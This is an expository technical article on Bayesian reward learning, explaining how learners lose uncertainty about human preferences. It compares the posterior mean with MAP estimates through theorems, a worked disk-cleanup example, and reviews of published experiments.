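# Losing uncertainty about human preferences too early in reward learning

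## What does it mean for a reward learner to keep or lose its uncertainty?

Reward learning is a family of machine learning methods that infer what people want from the choices they make, the options they prefer, and the tasks they demonstrate. The result is usually a reward function, which gives each outcome or response a number for how good it is for the person served. Engineers use reward learning when they cannot write the goal down well enough by hand. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging onto a busy motorway. A designer might reward the car for matching the speed of the traffic, but that rule leaves out how much room to keep in front and behind.

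Human behaviour usually fits more than one reward function. A system can keep many candidates, each with a probability, or commit to one and act as if it were certainly right. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued for starting with many. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) summarises his 2019 principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what these are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. But the paper notes that systems that infer rewards at scale, such as those for route-finding in Google Maps and for driving in heavy traffic, generally learn a single reward function.

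### From choices to rewards

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies the reward function and the system searches for a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour of someone assumed to be pursuing a reward and infers that reward. Arora and Doshi describe an early success in which researchers recorded an expert helicopter pilot, inferred the pilot's preferences over 24 features of the flight, and used them to train a remote-controlled helicopter to perform advanced manoeuvres.

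Many tasks are easier to judge than to demonstrate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which they preferred. A neural network learned to predict the answers, and a simulated robot trained on its scores learned to do a backflip after about an hour of human feedback. Developers now use the same idea to train language models. They often build a reward model by replacing the final output layer of a pretrained language model with a component that produces a single score, then training it on pairs of answers that people have compared (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). In one example from a public dataset, the model is asked whether it knows who the South African president is. The annotator preferred an answer that names Cyril Ramaphosa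 and adds that political positions change over one that reads "Jacob Zuma".

To get from choices to rewards, a learner needs an assumption about how the two are connected. The usual one treats people as Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they pick better options exponentially more often but do not always pick the best. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that this one formula covers comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and even the act of switching a robot off:

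$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

Here C is the set of options the person had, c is the one chosen, and r(c) is the reward of whatever c leads to. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks the best option, from choosing at random when β = 0 to always choosing the best in the limit as β goes to infinity. For a demonstration with many steps, researchers often apply the formula to each step and replace r(c) with the optimal Q-value, which is the total future reward, with later rewards discounted, from taking an action now and acting as well as possible afterwards.

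With two options and β set to 1, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which most reward models for language use:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The prompt is x, the two responses are y₁ and y₂, and ≻ means "is preferred to". Two responses with equal rewards are each preferred half the time. If their rewards differ by one unit, the one with the higher reward is preferred 73% of the time, and if they differ by three units, it is preferred 95% of the time.

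Bayes' rule then turns observed choices into probabilities for the competing reward functions:

$$P(r \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid r)\,P(r)}{P(D)}$$

D is the set of observed choices. P(r) is the prior, the probability of a reward function before any evidence. P(D | r) is the likelihood, the probability of exactly these choices if r were the true reward. The learner computes it by multiplying the probabilities that the choice formula gives for each observation. P(r | D) is the posterior, and dividing by P(D) makes the posterior probabilities sum to one. Suppose two candidate rewards start out equally probable. One scores response A one unit higher than response B, and the other does the reverse. One judgement in favour of A multiplies the odds on the first candidate by e, about 2.7, and raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.73. Five independent judgements for A would raise it from 0.5 to 0.993.

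### Why several rewards survive the evidence

That example converges quickly because the two candidates predict opposite choices. When candidates predict the same choices, the learner can't tell them apart however long it watches. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007), the first paper to treat the problem with Bayes' rule, illustrates this with a decision problem of four states, s₀ to s₃, and two actions. The expert takes action a₁ in every state. In s₁ that action leads back to s₁ with probability 0.4 and to s₂ or s₃ with probability 0.3 each. Every other action has a fixed result. The expert keeps going back to s₁, and at least three kinds of reward explain why. s₁ may itself be valuable, or the valuable state may be s₂ or s₃, and the expert returns to s₁ for the chance of reaching it. An expert who never made mistakes would act identically in all three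 cases, so a longer recording would not separate them. If there were an action leading directly to each of these states, though, the best action would be different under each reward.

This ambiguity has been known since the field began. Arora and Doshi recount that Andrew Ng and Russell noticed in 2000 that even a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, since it makes every action equally good. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions remain indistinguishable for each common type of data, even when the data are unlimited. They considered the ambiguity harmless for a given use if every reward function compatible with the data leads to the same result in that use. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*,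 Skalse and Abate (2024) found that, under the standard models of behaviour, the ambiguity is harmless when the learned reward is used in the environment where the system learned it, but that this isn't guaranteed in other environments.

Skalse and colleagues show that, counterintuitively, noisy comparisons can carry more information than perfect ones. The choices of a person who never errs reveal only which of two options they prefer, but a Boltzmann-rational person's error rate also reveals how strongly they prefer it. The researchers warn that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data. Real annotators' errors don't follow that exact form, and their data is limited.

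Even the best comparison data cannot determine the reward's zero point or its unit. The Bradley–Terry formula contains only the difference between two rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change the predicted preference. For language models, this amount can differ from prompt to prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Developers therefore set the zero point by convention. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI shifted the scores for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, so that answers written by its human labellers averaged zero. The unit is undetermined because β multiplies the reward. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the choice probabilities the same, so choices alone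 cannot distinguish strong preferences expressed carelessly from weak ones expressed carefully.

Adding a constant to all rewards or multiplying them by a positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, so neither change matters much for a learner that commits to one reward function. Scale matters a great deal for a learner that weighs several, because multiplying one candidate's rewards by ten lets that candidate dominate any average, even if its probability stays the same. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward networks and therefore normalised each one before averaging them. Assuming the same β under every candidate also gives them a common scale, but that is an assumption about people that is not tested against the data.

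### Three ways to lose uncertainty

A learner that holds many candidate reward functions, or could, may still pass on only one, called a *point estimate*. This may be the most probable reward function (MAP), at the peak of the posterior, or the posterior mean, which averages all the candidates weighted by their probabilities. Ramachandran and Amir considered the peak a poor representative when the posterior has several separate peaks, as it typically does in these problems. A theorem shows that the mean can replace the full posterior without harm for some purposes. Most systems never compute a posterior. They search directly for the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable, a practice that Jeon and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of the full calculation. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring uncertainty in reward models, finds that most approaches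 for language models still rely on single estimates.

The probability that a Bradley–Terry model outputs describes the noise in human judgements given one reward function, not uncertainty about which reward function is right. Suppose a learner predicts a 50% chance that people will prefer answer A to answer B. Every plausible reward function might rate A and B as equal, in which case more data will not change the prediction. Or half the probability might lie on a reward function under which A wins 95% of the time and half on one under which it wins 5% of the time. In this second case the doubt is epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of evidence, and a few more judgements would resolve much of it. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) separate the two by splitting a prediction's total uncertainty into the average noise within each candidate reward function and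 the disagreement between candidates. This split cannot be computed from a single score. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that standard reward models with one output provide no uncertainty.

*Trusting a wrong likelihood.* A learner can do the whole Bayesian calculation and keep every candidate, yet still end up far too sure because its likelihood is wrong. In the earlier example, two candidate rewards disagree about A and B by one unit. If people really choose with β = 1, one judgement in favour of A warrants a probability of 0.73 for the candidate that favours A. A learner that assumes β = 3 multiplies the odds by about 20 instead of 2.7 and reaches 0.95. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds that overestimating β is particularly harmful to inference. Many other parts of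 the model can also be wrong. Skalse and Abate argue that every practical model of how preferences produce behaviour will be misspecified, since a complete one would amount to solving much of psychology.

Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a large neural network. A common substitute is to train several reward models separately, as an ensemble, and use their disagreement to estimate the width of the posterior. But the models may start from the same pretrained language model and learn from the same comparisons. If the annotators tended to favour long answers, all the models may learn to reward length, and their agreement about a long, wrong answer then reflects only their shared training. Hahami and colleagues list shared failures of this kind as a known weakness of ensembles. Christiano and colleagues, who used disagreement between networks to decide which clips to show people, called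 it a crude approximation to uncertainty.

Other approximations can shrink the spread too. Bajgar and colleagues criticise a fast method from 2021 that computes a distribution over rewards but ties it to a single estimate of the Q-values, and so to a single policy. The resulting distribution is much narrower than the true posterior, even if the likelihood is right.

These failures need different fixes, and a system can have all of them at once. If a learner has a good posterior, averaging over the candidate reward functions instead of taking the most probable one preserves its uncertainty. Averaging doesn't correct a posterior that assigns a probability of 0.95 when the evidence supports 0.73. A better model of human choice corrects that probability, but it won't make five near-copies of a network disagree.

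### Narrowing that the evidence warrants

A posterior should narrow as evidence comes in; a learner that stayed at 0.5 after five clear judgements would be wasting them. Calibration is the standard for telling warranted confidence from false confidence. A learner is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its hypotheses are true, so the hypotheses it gives 0.6 should be true about 60% of the time. *RewardUQ* measures this for reward models by grouping predictions of similar probability and comparing each group with the share of human judgements that agreed. This tests only predictions about choices, because nobody observes the true reward. Two rewards that predict the same choices would therefore pass equally well.

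A fall in the posterior's spread is, on its own, weak evidence that a reward learner has resolved the ambiguity about the reward. Bou and colleagues inferred the reward behind a language model that had been trained to be less toxic. They compared its answers with the original model's in several rounds, using the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. They treat a steady fall in the posterior's spread as evidence that the ambiguity is shrinking. But with their bell-shaped prior on the reward's weights and Bradley–Terry likelihood, the fitted spread falls with every informative pair, whichever answer is labelled "preferred", so randomly labelled pairs would shrink it too. Their better evidence comes from training the original model on the mean of the final posterior, which reduced toxicity about as much as training it on the true reward, a known toxicity classifier. Researchers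 who study real people can't make this comparison because they don't have the true reward.

### A running example and a measure of loss

A small invented case makes the costs easier to follow. Someone asks an assistant to free up space on a full disk. The evidence leaves two hypotheses about what this person wants. Under H1 the person needs the space at once and cares little for the old files; under H2 some of those files are precious. The calibrated probability of H1 is 0.6 and that of H2 is 0.4. The assistant can delete everything old (the fast action), go through the files one by one (the careful action), or delete the obvious clutter and archive the rest (the middle action). The rewards, in a common unit, are these:

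| Action | Reward if H1 is true (probability 0.6) | Reward if H2 is true (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | −20 |
| Careful | 0 | 10 |
| Middle | 7 | 6 |

The assistant may also be able to ask the person which hypothesis is true. Asking reduces the payoff by 1, and the person always answers correctly. The assistant can then choose among the same three actions.

Loss here means expected true reward forgone. It would be possible to measure instead how far the learned reward function lies from the true one, but Arora and Doshi give good reasons against that. Two rewards that differ only in shift and scale look far apart and lead to the same behaviour, while two that are nearly identical can differ in the one state where everything depends on the choice. So the measure should be what the behaviour is worth to the person. For an action a,

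$$\text{loss}(a) = \max_{b} \sum_{h} p(h)\, r_h(b) \;-\; \sum_{h} p(h)\, r_h(a)$$

where p(h) is the calibrated probability of hypothesis h and r_h(a) is the reward of a if h is true. The maximum runs over everything the learner could have done. Where asking is possible it counts as one of the options, worth the best action under whichever hypothesis is true, minus the cost of the question. Ramachandran and Amir use a stricter benchmark, the reward of someone who knew the truth from the start. For a given set of probabilities and payoffs, that adds the same amount to the loss of every action and leaves their order unchanged.

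The formula must use calibrated probabilities, even when the learner's own probabilities differ. An assistant that had wrongly assigned H1 a probability of 0.99 would calculate from its own probabilities that deleting everything loses nothing compared with the other two actions.

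## When does replacing the posterior by one reward function cost nothing?

If a learner has to act on what it already knows, and only expected reward matters, it can replace the posterior with its mean. Ramachandran and Amir proved this in 2007, and their short proof shows which assumptions the result depends on.

### The theorem

Ramachandran and Amir consider a learner that knows its environment's dynamics and has a distribution P over reward functions with mean r̄. They measure a policy's loss against the best achievable value under the true reward, and prove that the policy that is optimal for r̄ has the lowest expected loss over P.

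Fix a policy π and a starting state s. The policy and the dynamics together determine how often the system will visit each state, whatever the true reward is. The value of the policy is therefore a weighted sum of rewards:

$$V^\pi(s; r) = \sum_{s'} d_\pi(s, s')\, r(s')$$

Here d_π(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to s′ when starting from s, with later visits discounted. In matrix form the value is (I − γT^π)⁻¹r, where T^π holds the transition probabilities under π and γ is the discount factor; the numbers d_π are the entries of the inverse matrix. Since r enters only as a factor, taking the average over P gives

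$$\mathbb{E}_{r \sim P}\big[V^\pi(s; r)\big] = \sum_{s'} d_\pi(s, s')\, \bar r(s') = V^\pi(s; \bar r)$$

A policy's average value over all the candidate reward functions equals its value under the mean reward, so the policy that maximises one also maximises the other. That policy also has the lowest expected loss, because the benchmark used to measure loss is the same for every policy.

Ramachandran and Amir claim slightly more than this. They state the result for every p-norm of the vector of losses from each starting state. The proof works for p = 1, where the norm is just the sum of the losses, but for larger p the claim can fail. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely and there are two starting states, each with its own choice. In the first state, action a loses 1 under the first reward and nothing under the second, while b loses nothing under the first and 1.2 under the second.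 In the second state, c loses nothing under the first reward and 1 under the second, while d loses 1.2 under the first and nothing under the second. The mean reward favours a and c, whose losses have a 2-norm of 1 under either reward. But the losses from b and c have a 2-norm of 0 under the first reward and 1.56 under the second, which averages 0.78. In practice a weighted sum is usually the right measure, because the expected loss weights each starting state by its probability, and the theorem holds for any such weights.

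### The disk example

In the example of the full disk, the mean reward of each action is

- fast: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- careful: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4
- middle: 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 6 = 6.6

A learner that commits to the most probable hypothesis, H1, uses only the rewards 10, 0 and 7, and deletes everything old. A learner that commits to the mean reward function chooses the middle action. Both replace the posterior with a single reward function, but the first learner loses 8.6 and the second loses nothing. The middle action isn't the best one under either hypothesis, so a learner that considers only one of them will never choose it.

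Committing to the more likely hypothesis loses nothing once the evidence is strong enough. If H1 has probability p, the expected reward is 30p − 20 for the fast action, 10 − 10p for the careful one and 6 + p for the middle one. The fast action is best when p is above 0.90 and the careful one when p is below 0.36. In either case, both point estimates lead to the best action. The loss from using the most probable hypothesis peaks near p = 0.5, where a tiny change in the evidence switches the learner from the careful action to the fast one and raises the loss from 1.5 to 11.5.

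The two estimates also coincide when the posterior is a symmetric bell curve, because its peak is then its mean. Hahami and colleagues describe some reward models for language that keep a Gaussian posterior over only the last layer of the network, so choosing the peak or the mean makes no difference for them.

### Adding a penalty for straying

Developers rarely train a language model on reward alone. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, typically the model as it was before this stage of training. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the standard objective, which is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic check of correctness:

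$$J(\pi; r) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses drawn from π, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty does not contain r. Averaging J over the posterior therefore replaces r with r̄ in the first term and leaves the second unchanged, so the mean is still sufficient. The best policy is

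$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\bar r(x, y)/\tau}$$

and no other policy does as well, as *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) proves for a general reward. The form is much older than language models: physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) shows that any policy π falls short of the optimal policy π* by exactly τ KL(π‖π*), which gives the loss from training on the wrong reward. Suppose the disk assistant initially picks each of the three actions a third of the time, and τ = 5. Training on the mean reward gives probabilities of 10% for fast, 34% for careful and 56% for middle, while training on H1 alone gives 59%, 8% and 33%. The shortfall from training on H1 alone is 3.8, less than half of the 8.6 without a penalty, because the penalty keeps both policies close to the initial one. A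 weaker penalty would bring the shortfall back towards 8.6.

The result depends on averaging the rewards themselves. Hahami and colleagues derive another rule by treating e^{r/τ} as the probability that a response is "optimal" (after shifting the rewards so that the highest is zero) and averaging that probability over the candidates. This replaces each reward with τ log E[e^{r/τ}], which is never below the mean. If the posterior for a response's reward is Gaussian with variance σ², the rule adds σ²/(2τ) to the mean, so uncertainty makes a response look better. With τ = 5, the fast action in the disk example scores highest, at 7.5, even though its expected reward is −2. The middle action scores 6.6 and the careful one 6.3. Hahami and colleagues also derive a cautious rule that subtracts the variance term. Both rules approach the mean as τ grows, but neither maximises expected reward minus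 the penalty at a finite τ.

### The case against the mean

Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), argued for using the most probable reward instead of the posterior mean. They objected that the mean averages over the whole space of reward functions, including infinitely many that would have made the expert behave differently, so the best policy for the mean reward may contradict the demonstrations. Choosing the most probable reward involves no averaging. They also showed that several well-known methods of inverse reinforcement learning, although not presented as Bayesian, search for the most probable reward under some prior and likelihood. Later work, including *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), has repeated their objection to the mean.

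Replacing the posterior by its mean can give the wrong policy, as an example with five states in a row, s₁ to s₅, shows. Action a₁ moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and a₂ always leads to s₁. The true reward is 0.1 in s₁, 1 in s₅ and 0 in between. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy is to take a₁ everywhere. The learner knows the three middle rewards, sees the expert's best action in every state, and has to infer the other two rewards. Its priors are normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0.1 for s₁ and on 1 for s₅, and it assumes that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The posterior mean then makes a₂ the best action in s₁, while the most probable reward function gives the right policy. Under a uniform prior, the mean gives the wrong action in both s₁ and s₂.

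Choi and Kim point out that the posterior mean fails even though they had centred the prior on the true reward. But restricting the rewards to the interval from 0 to 1 moves the prior means to about 0.47 and 0.54, so the two ends of the chain have almost equal expected rewards before any behaviour is observed. If a move past either end leaves the agent where it is, a₁ is the best action in s₁ only when s₅ is worth at least 3.9 times as much as s₁. The restriction leaves the prior's peaks at the true values, 0.1 and 1, so the comparison favoured the most probable reward over the mean from the start.

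The likelihood is also wrong for this expert, who never errs. Choi and Kim used the Boltzmann-rational likelihood, which treats each observed action as a possible mistake. Their own analysis shows that the rewards for which a given policy is optimal satisfy a set of linear inequalities. These rewards form a convex region, so any average of points inside it is also inside it. A likelihood that ruled out mistakes would leave no posterior probability outside the region, so the posterior mean would be inside it too. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (2012) gives an example of such a posterior, a Gaussian prior truncated by linear constraints. Returning to s₁ would be a sensible bet if the learner had reason to suspect a mistake there. In the chain, however, the learner averages over a posterior that allows for mistakes this expert never makes.

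### The mean and the peak in experiments

Choi and Kim also ran both estimates on larger problems. They built square grids in which 30% of moves fail and send the agent in a random direction, divided each grid into regions, and gave each region a reward weight drawn from a bell curve. The learner saw ten demonstrations of 50 steps each. The table shows how much less value the learned policy achieved than the expert's, averaged over ten sets of demonstrations. "True prior" means the learner's prior was the distribution the weights were drawn from.

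| Reward weights | Grid | Mean, true prior | MAP, true prior | Mean, uniform prior | MAP, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 24 × 24 | 2.21 | 0.16 | 1.38 | 0.13 |
| 144 | 24 × 24 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 64 | 32 × 32 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 1.63 |
| 256 | 32 × 32 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 2.24 | 1.34 |

The most probable (MAP) reward does better in seven of the eight comparisons, but some of the numbers seem inconsistent with a correctly computed mean. With 36 weights, the mean lost more under the true prior than under a uniform one, although the right prior should help on average. With the right prior and likelihood, the posterior mean also has the smallest expected squared error of any estimate, yet under the true prior the MAP weights were slightly closer to the truth in all four settings (0.83 against 0.86 with 36 weights, for example). Under the uniform prior, the mean's weights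 were closer in all four settings, although Choi and Kim say MAP was consistently better on both measures. Some of this may be chance, since there were only ten sets of demonstrations and no error bars.

The sampler is another possible cause. The mean of such a posterior can't be calculated directly, so Choi and Kim estimated it with Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, which takes a random walk through the space of rewards and averages the points it visits. It took much longer to converge than the search for the peak, and the table has no results for it at 576 or 1,024 weights. Ramachandran and Amir had proved that it converges quickly, but only for a uniform prior and for rewards so small that the likelihood varies by no more than a constant factor across the whole space. Shrinking the rewards to meet that limit while keeping the rationality coefficient fixed changes the posterior, because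 it amounts to assuming a more careless expert. The limit therefore matters, although Ramachandran and Amir considered it harmless because the rewards can be scaled up again afterwards.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, tested the 2007 method and found that its starting point mattered most. It improved only slightly on the reward function they started it with, and starting from a random draw from the prior generally gave worse results. They report checking that they drew enough samples for convergence, but a converged sampler should give the same answer from any starting point. They attributed the poor results to a restrictive prior and called the form of the likelihood an ad hoc choice.

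Choi and Kim's simulated car race is harder to dismiss, because sampling should be easier with only five reward weights. An expert who likes to drive fast needed about 20 steps to reach the goal, while the policy from the most probable reward (MAP) needed 25 and the policy from the mean needed 33. The two sets of weights were nearly identical. Both gave speed too much weight, 0.29 for MAP and 0.32 for the mean against a true 0.1, and the slightly larger value was enough to keep the mean policy's car driving fast around the track for longer. For an expert who prefers to drive slowly, both estimates worked. The fast driver's result doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns the average over all the experts that the posterior allows. MAP can always do better for a particular expert, especially one whose weights lie almost exactly at the prior's peak, as the fast driver's do.

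In Ramachandran and Amir's experiments on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the posterior mean gave lower reward error and policy loss than an earlier algorithm by Ng and Russell. Ramachandran and Amir had shown that this algorithm returns the most probable reward under a particular prior if the expert is perfect and the learner knows the expert's whole policy. But their simulated experts were imperfect and the two methods used different priors, so this isn't a clean comparison of the mean with the most probable reward either.

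A later test avoids much of the sampling problem. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, learned to play Atari games from twelve ranked demonstrations. They trained a network to turn each screen into 64 features, froze it, and inferred only the weights on those features. That made sampling cheap enough to draw 200,000 reward functions per game. They then trained one player on the mean reward and another on the most probable one:

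| Game | Score with mean reward | Score with MAP reward |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 5,505 | 5,870 |
| Breakout | 391 | 393 |
| Enduro | 488 | 135 |
| Seaquest | 735 | 606 |
| Space Invaders | 1,119 | 961 |

Each score is an average over 30 games. Only the gaps in Enduro and Seaquest are large compared with the variation between games, and the mean did better in both. However, training a player again on the same reward might change the scores. In a workshop version of the work, *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, Brown and Niekum (2019) found that the most probable reward did better than the mean on four of five games. The experiments do not establish which is better in general, but they show that a badly estimated mean can be worse than a well-estimated most probable reward, which usually takes much less computation to find.

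### Averaging needs a common unit

Averaging reward functions requires a common scale, which neither better sampling nor richer choices can supply. *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (2013) restates von Neumann and Morgenstern's result that even a person's choices between gambles don't determine the unit of that person's utility function.

Suppose someone writes the rewards under H1 in a unit one tenth the size, so that they become 100, 0 and 70. With the probability of H1 still at 0.6, the averages are 52 for fast, 4 for careful and 44.4 for middle, so the assistant deletes everything old. If the rewards under H2 are multiplied by ten instead, the averages are −74 for fast, 40 for careful and 28.2 for middle, so the assistant takes the careful action. With the rewards under H2 fixed, the middle action has the highest average only if the rewards under H1 are multiplied by a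 factor between about 0.38 and 5.8.

Boutilier (2003) warned that the decisions of any system that averages over possible utility functions depend on how each function is represented. A convention for normalising the functions makes the answer definite, but different conventions give different answers. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) uses two, one in which a person's weights add up to 1 and one in which the weight vector has length 1. These are interchangeable for a single person but not for an average. Suppose one hypothesis has the weights (1, 0) on two features, the other has equal weights on both, and the two hypotheses are equally likely. If the weights add up to 1, the mean is (0.75, 0.25), and a unit of the first feature is worth three units of the second. If the vectors have length 1, the mean is about (0.85,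 0.35), and a unit of the first feature is worth only about 2.4 units of the second. A learner choosing between one unit of the first feature and 2.7 units of the second would therefore choose the first feature under the first convention and the second feature under the other. Brown and colleagues used length 1 when they compared policies across their posterior.

The unit has a meaning only if some difference in reward is the same size under every hypothesis. In the disk example, the penalty for asking a question can be that difference, because answering takes the person the same trouble whether or not the old files are precious. Setting the penalty to 1 under both hypotheses therefore gives them a common unit. The most probable reward function doesn't need a common unit, but when the candidates form a continuum, it can depend on how the rewards are described. The peak of a probability density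 can move when the same rewards are expressed in other coordinates, such as their logarithms.

### What else the theorem requires

The proof assumes that the system learns nothing more about the reward, so the visit counts d_π are the same whichever reward is true. That fails once the policy can react to new evidence about the person, such as the answer to a question or an attempt to switch the system off. The system then visits different states under different rewards, and the mean reward no longer determines the policy's value. Uncertainty about the environment is harmless only if it is independent of the uncertainty about the reward. Otherwise, the average of the product of visits and rewards differs from the product of their averages.

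*No aversion to risk.* The agent must treat two policies with the same mean reward as equally good, even if one of them would be a disaster under some of the candidate reward functions. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) noted that planning for expected reward is equivalent to planning with the mean reward function, so it would have ignored the uncertainty they had inferred. They planned for the worst of several sampled reward functions instead.

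The posterior must be correct, because averaging over it doesn't fix wrong probabilities. If the disk assistant gives H1 a probability of 0.95 when the calibrated figure is 0.6, it picks the fast action even when it uses the mean reward function, and loses the same 8.6 as it would using the most probable hypothesis.

*A posterior that covers the situation.* The mean reward can also guide a policy in a new environment, but in states unlike any in the data it reflects the prior and the learner's way of extrapolating more than the person's preferences. Brown and colleagues found a clear example in the game Beam Rider. They evaluated a policy that never acts and so survives until the emulator stops the game after almost 100,000 steps, more than 30 times as long as the games of their partly trained players. A small positive reward for every step would be enough to give such a long game a high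 predicted return. Averaged over the posterior, the idle policy's predicted return was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of those players, even though the idle policy scored no points in the actual game and that player scored 2,587.

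## How much do statisticians gain by averaging models instead of choosing one?

An analyst often has several plausible models of the same data. She can pick the one that fits best and treat it as true, or she can use Bayesian model averaging, which predicts with all of them and weights each by its posterior probability. *A brief overview of Bayesian Model Averaging* (Sroka, Lee and colleagues, 2006) dates the basic method to 1978 and credits computing power and new theory with making it practical in the 1990s. Reward learning involves the same choice between one hypothesis and many, but nobody ever observes the true reward. Statisticians can eventually check their forecasts of an oil price or a patient's survival against what happened, so their record with averaging is useful here.

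### The average and its weights

Madigan and Raftery (1991), in *Model Selection and Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Graphical Models*, give the formula as

$$p(\Delta \mid D) = \sum_{k} p(\Delta \mid M_k, D)\, p(M_k \mid D), \qquad p(M_k \mid D) \propto p(D \mid M_k)\, p(M_k)$$

Here Δ is whatever the analyst wants to know, D is the data, and M₁, M₂ and so on are the models. A model's weight is its prior probability multiplied by its marginal likelihood p(D | M_k), which is the probability of the data under the model, averaged over the prior on the model's parameters.

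The sum can include an enormous number of models. Madigan and Raftery count about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ causal models of one common type for just ten variables. They proposed keeping only the models inside "Occam's window". In their examples, this excluded any model more than 20 times less probable than the best one, and any model that contained a simpler, more probable one. They regarded this as the correct treatment rather than an approximation, because scientists discard theories that predict far worse than their rivals.

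The weights also depend on details that barely affect the predictions. Suppose the data put a parameter between −1 and 1. In *Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions (with Discussion)*, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018) point out that a bell-shaped prior with a standard deviation of 10 is already almost flat over that range. Widening it to 100 hardly changes the fitted model, yet it divides the model's posterior probability by about 10. The priors on feature weights cause the same problem for a reward learner that compares feature sets of different sizes.

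### Two bounds on the log score

The usual measure of a probabilistic forecast is the log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what then happened. Lower scores are better. Let p_k be the forecast of model k, w_k its weight, and q the weighted average of the forecasts. In the 1994 version of their paper, Madigan and Raftery showed that if Δ really follows q, no single model has a better expected log score than the average. The difference between model j and the average is

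$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[-\log p_j(\Delta)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[-\log q(\Delta)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log \frac{q(\Delta)}{p_j(\Delta)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_j) \ge 0$$

This gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, which can't be negative. The logarithm is concave, so the expected value of log(p_j/q) is at most the logarithm of the expected value of p_j/q, which is at most log 1 = 0. The gap is zero only if model j and the average make the same forecast.

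In the disk example, suppose the assistant has to predict whether the person will approve a bulk deletion. The probability of approval is 0.9 under H1 and 0.2 under H2, so the average forecast is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. Its expected log score is 0.66, against 0.94 for a forecast from H1 alone (lower is better). The average forecast scores 0.20 worse than H1's if H1 is true and 0.99 better if H2 is true, which gives an expected advantage of 0.28 when the two cases are weighted by their probabilities.

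The inequality is weaker than it looks, because it takes the averaged belief to be correct. Anyone who reports an honest forecast expects, by their own lights, to outscore every alternative. But there is also a bound in the opposite direction, and it requires no assumption about the data at all. Let the average predict a whole sequence y₁, …, y_n, updating its weights by Bayes' rule after each observation. When its successive predictions are multiplied together, the intermediate terms cancel and leave the weighted average of the probabilities that the models gave to the entire sequence. That average is at least as large as any one of its terms:

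$$q(y_1, \dots, y_n) = \sum_k w_k\, p_k(y_1, \dots, y_n) \;\ge\; w_j\, p_j(y_1, \dots, y_n)$$

$$-\log q(y_1, \dots, y_n) \;\le\; -\log p_j(y_1, \dots, y_n) + \log \frac{1}{w_j}$$

Here w_j is the prior weight. Over the whole sequence, however long, the average trails any candidate by at most log(1/w_j).

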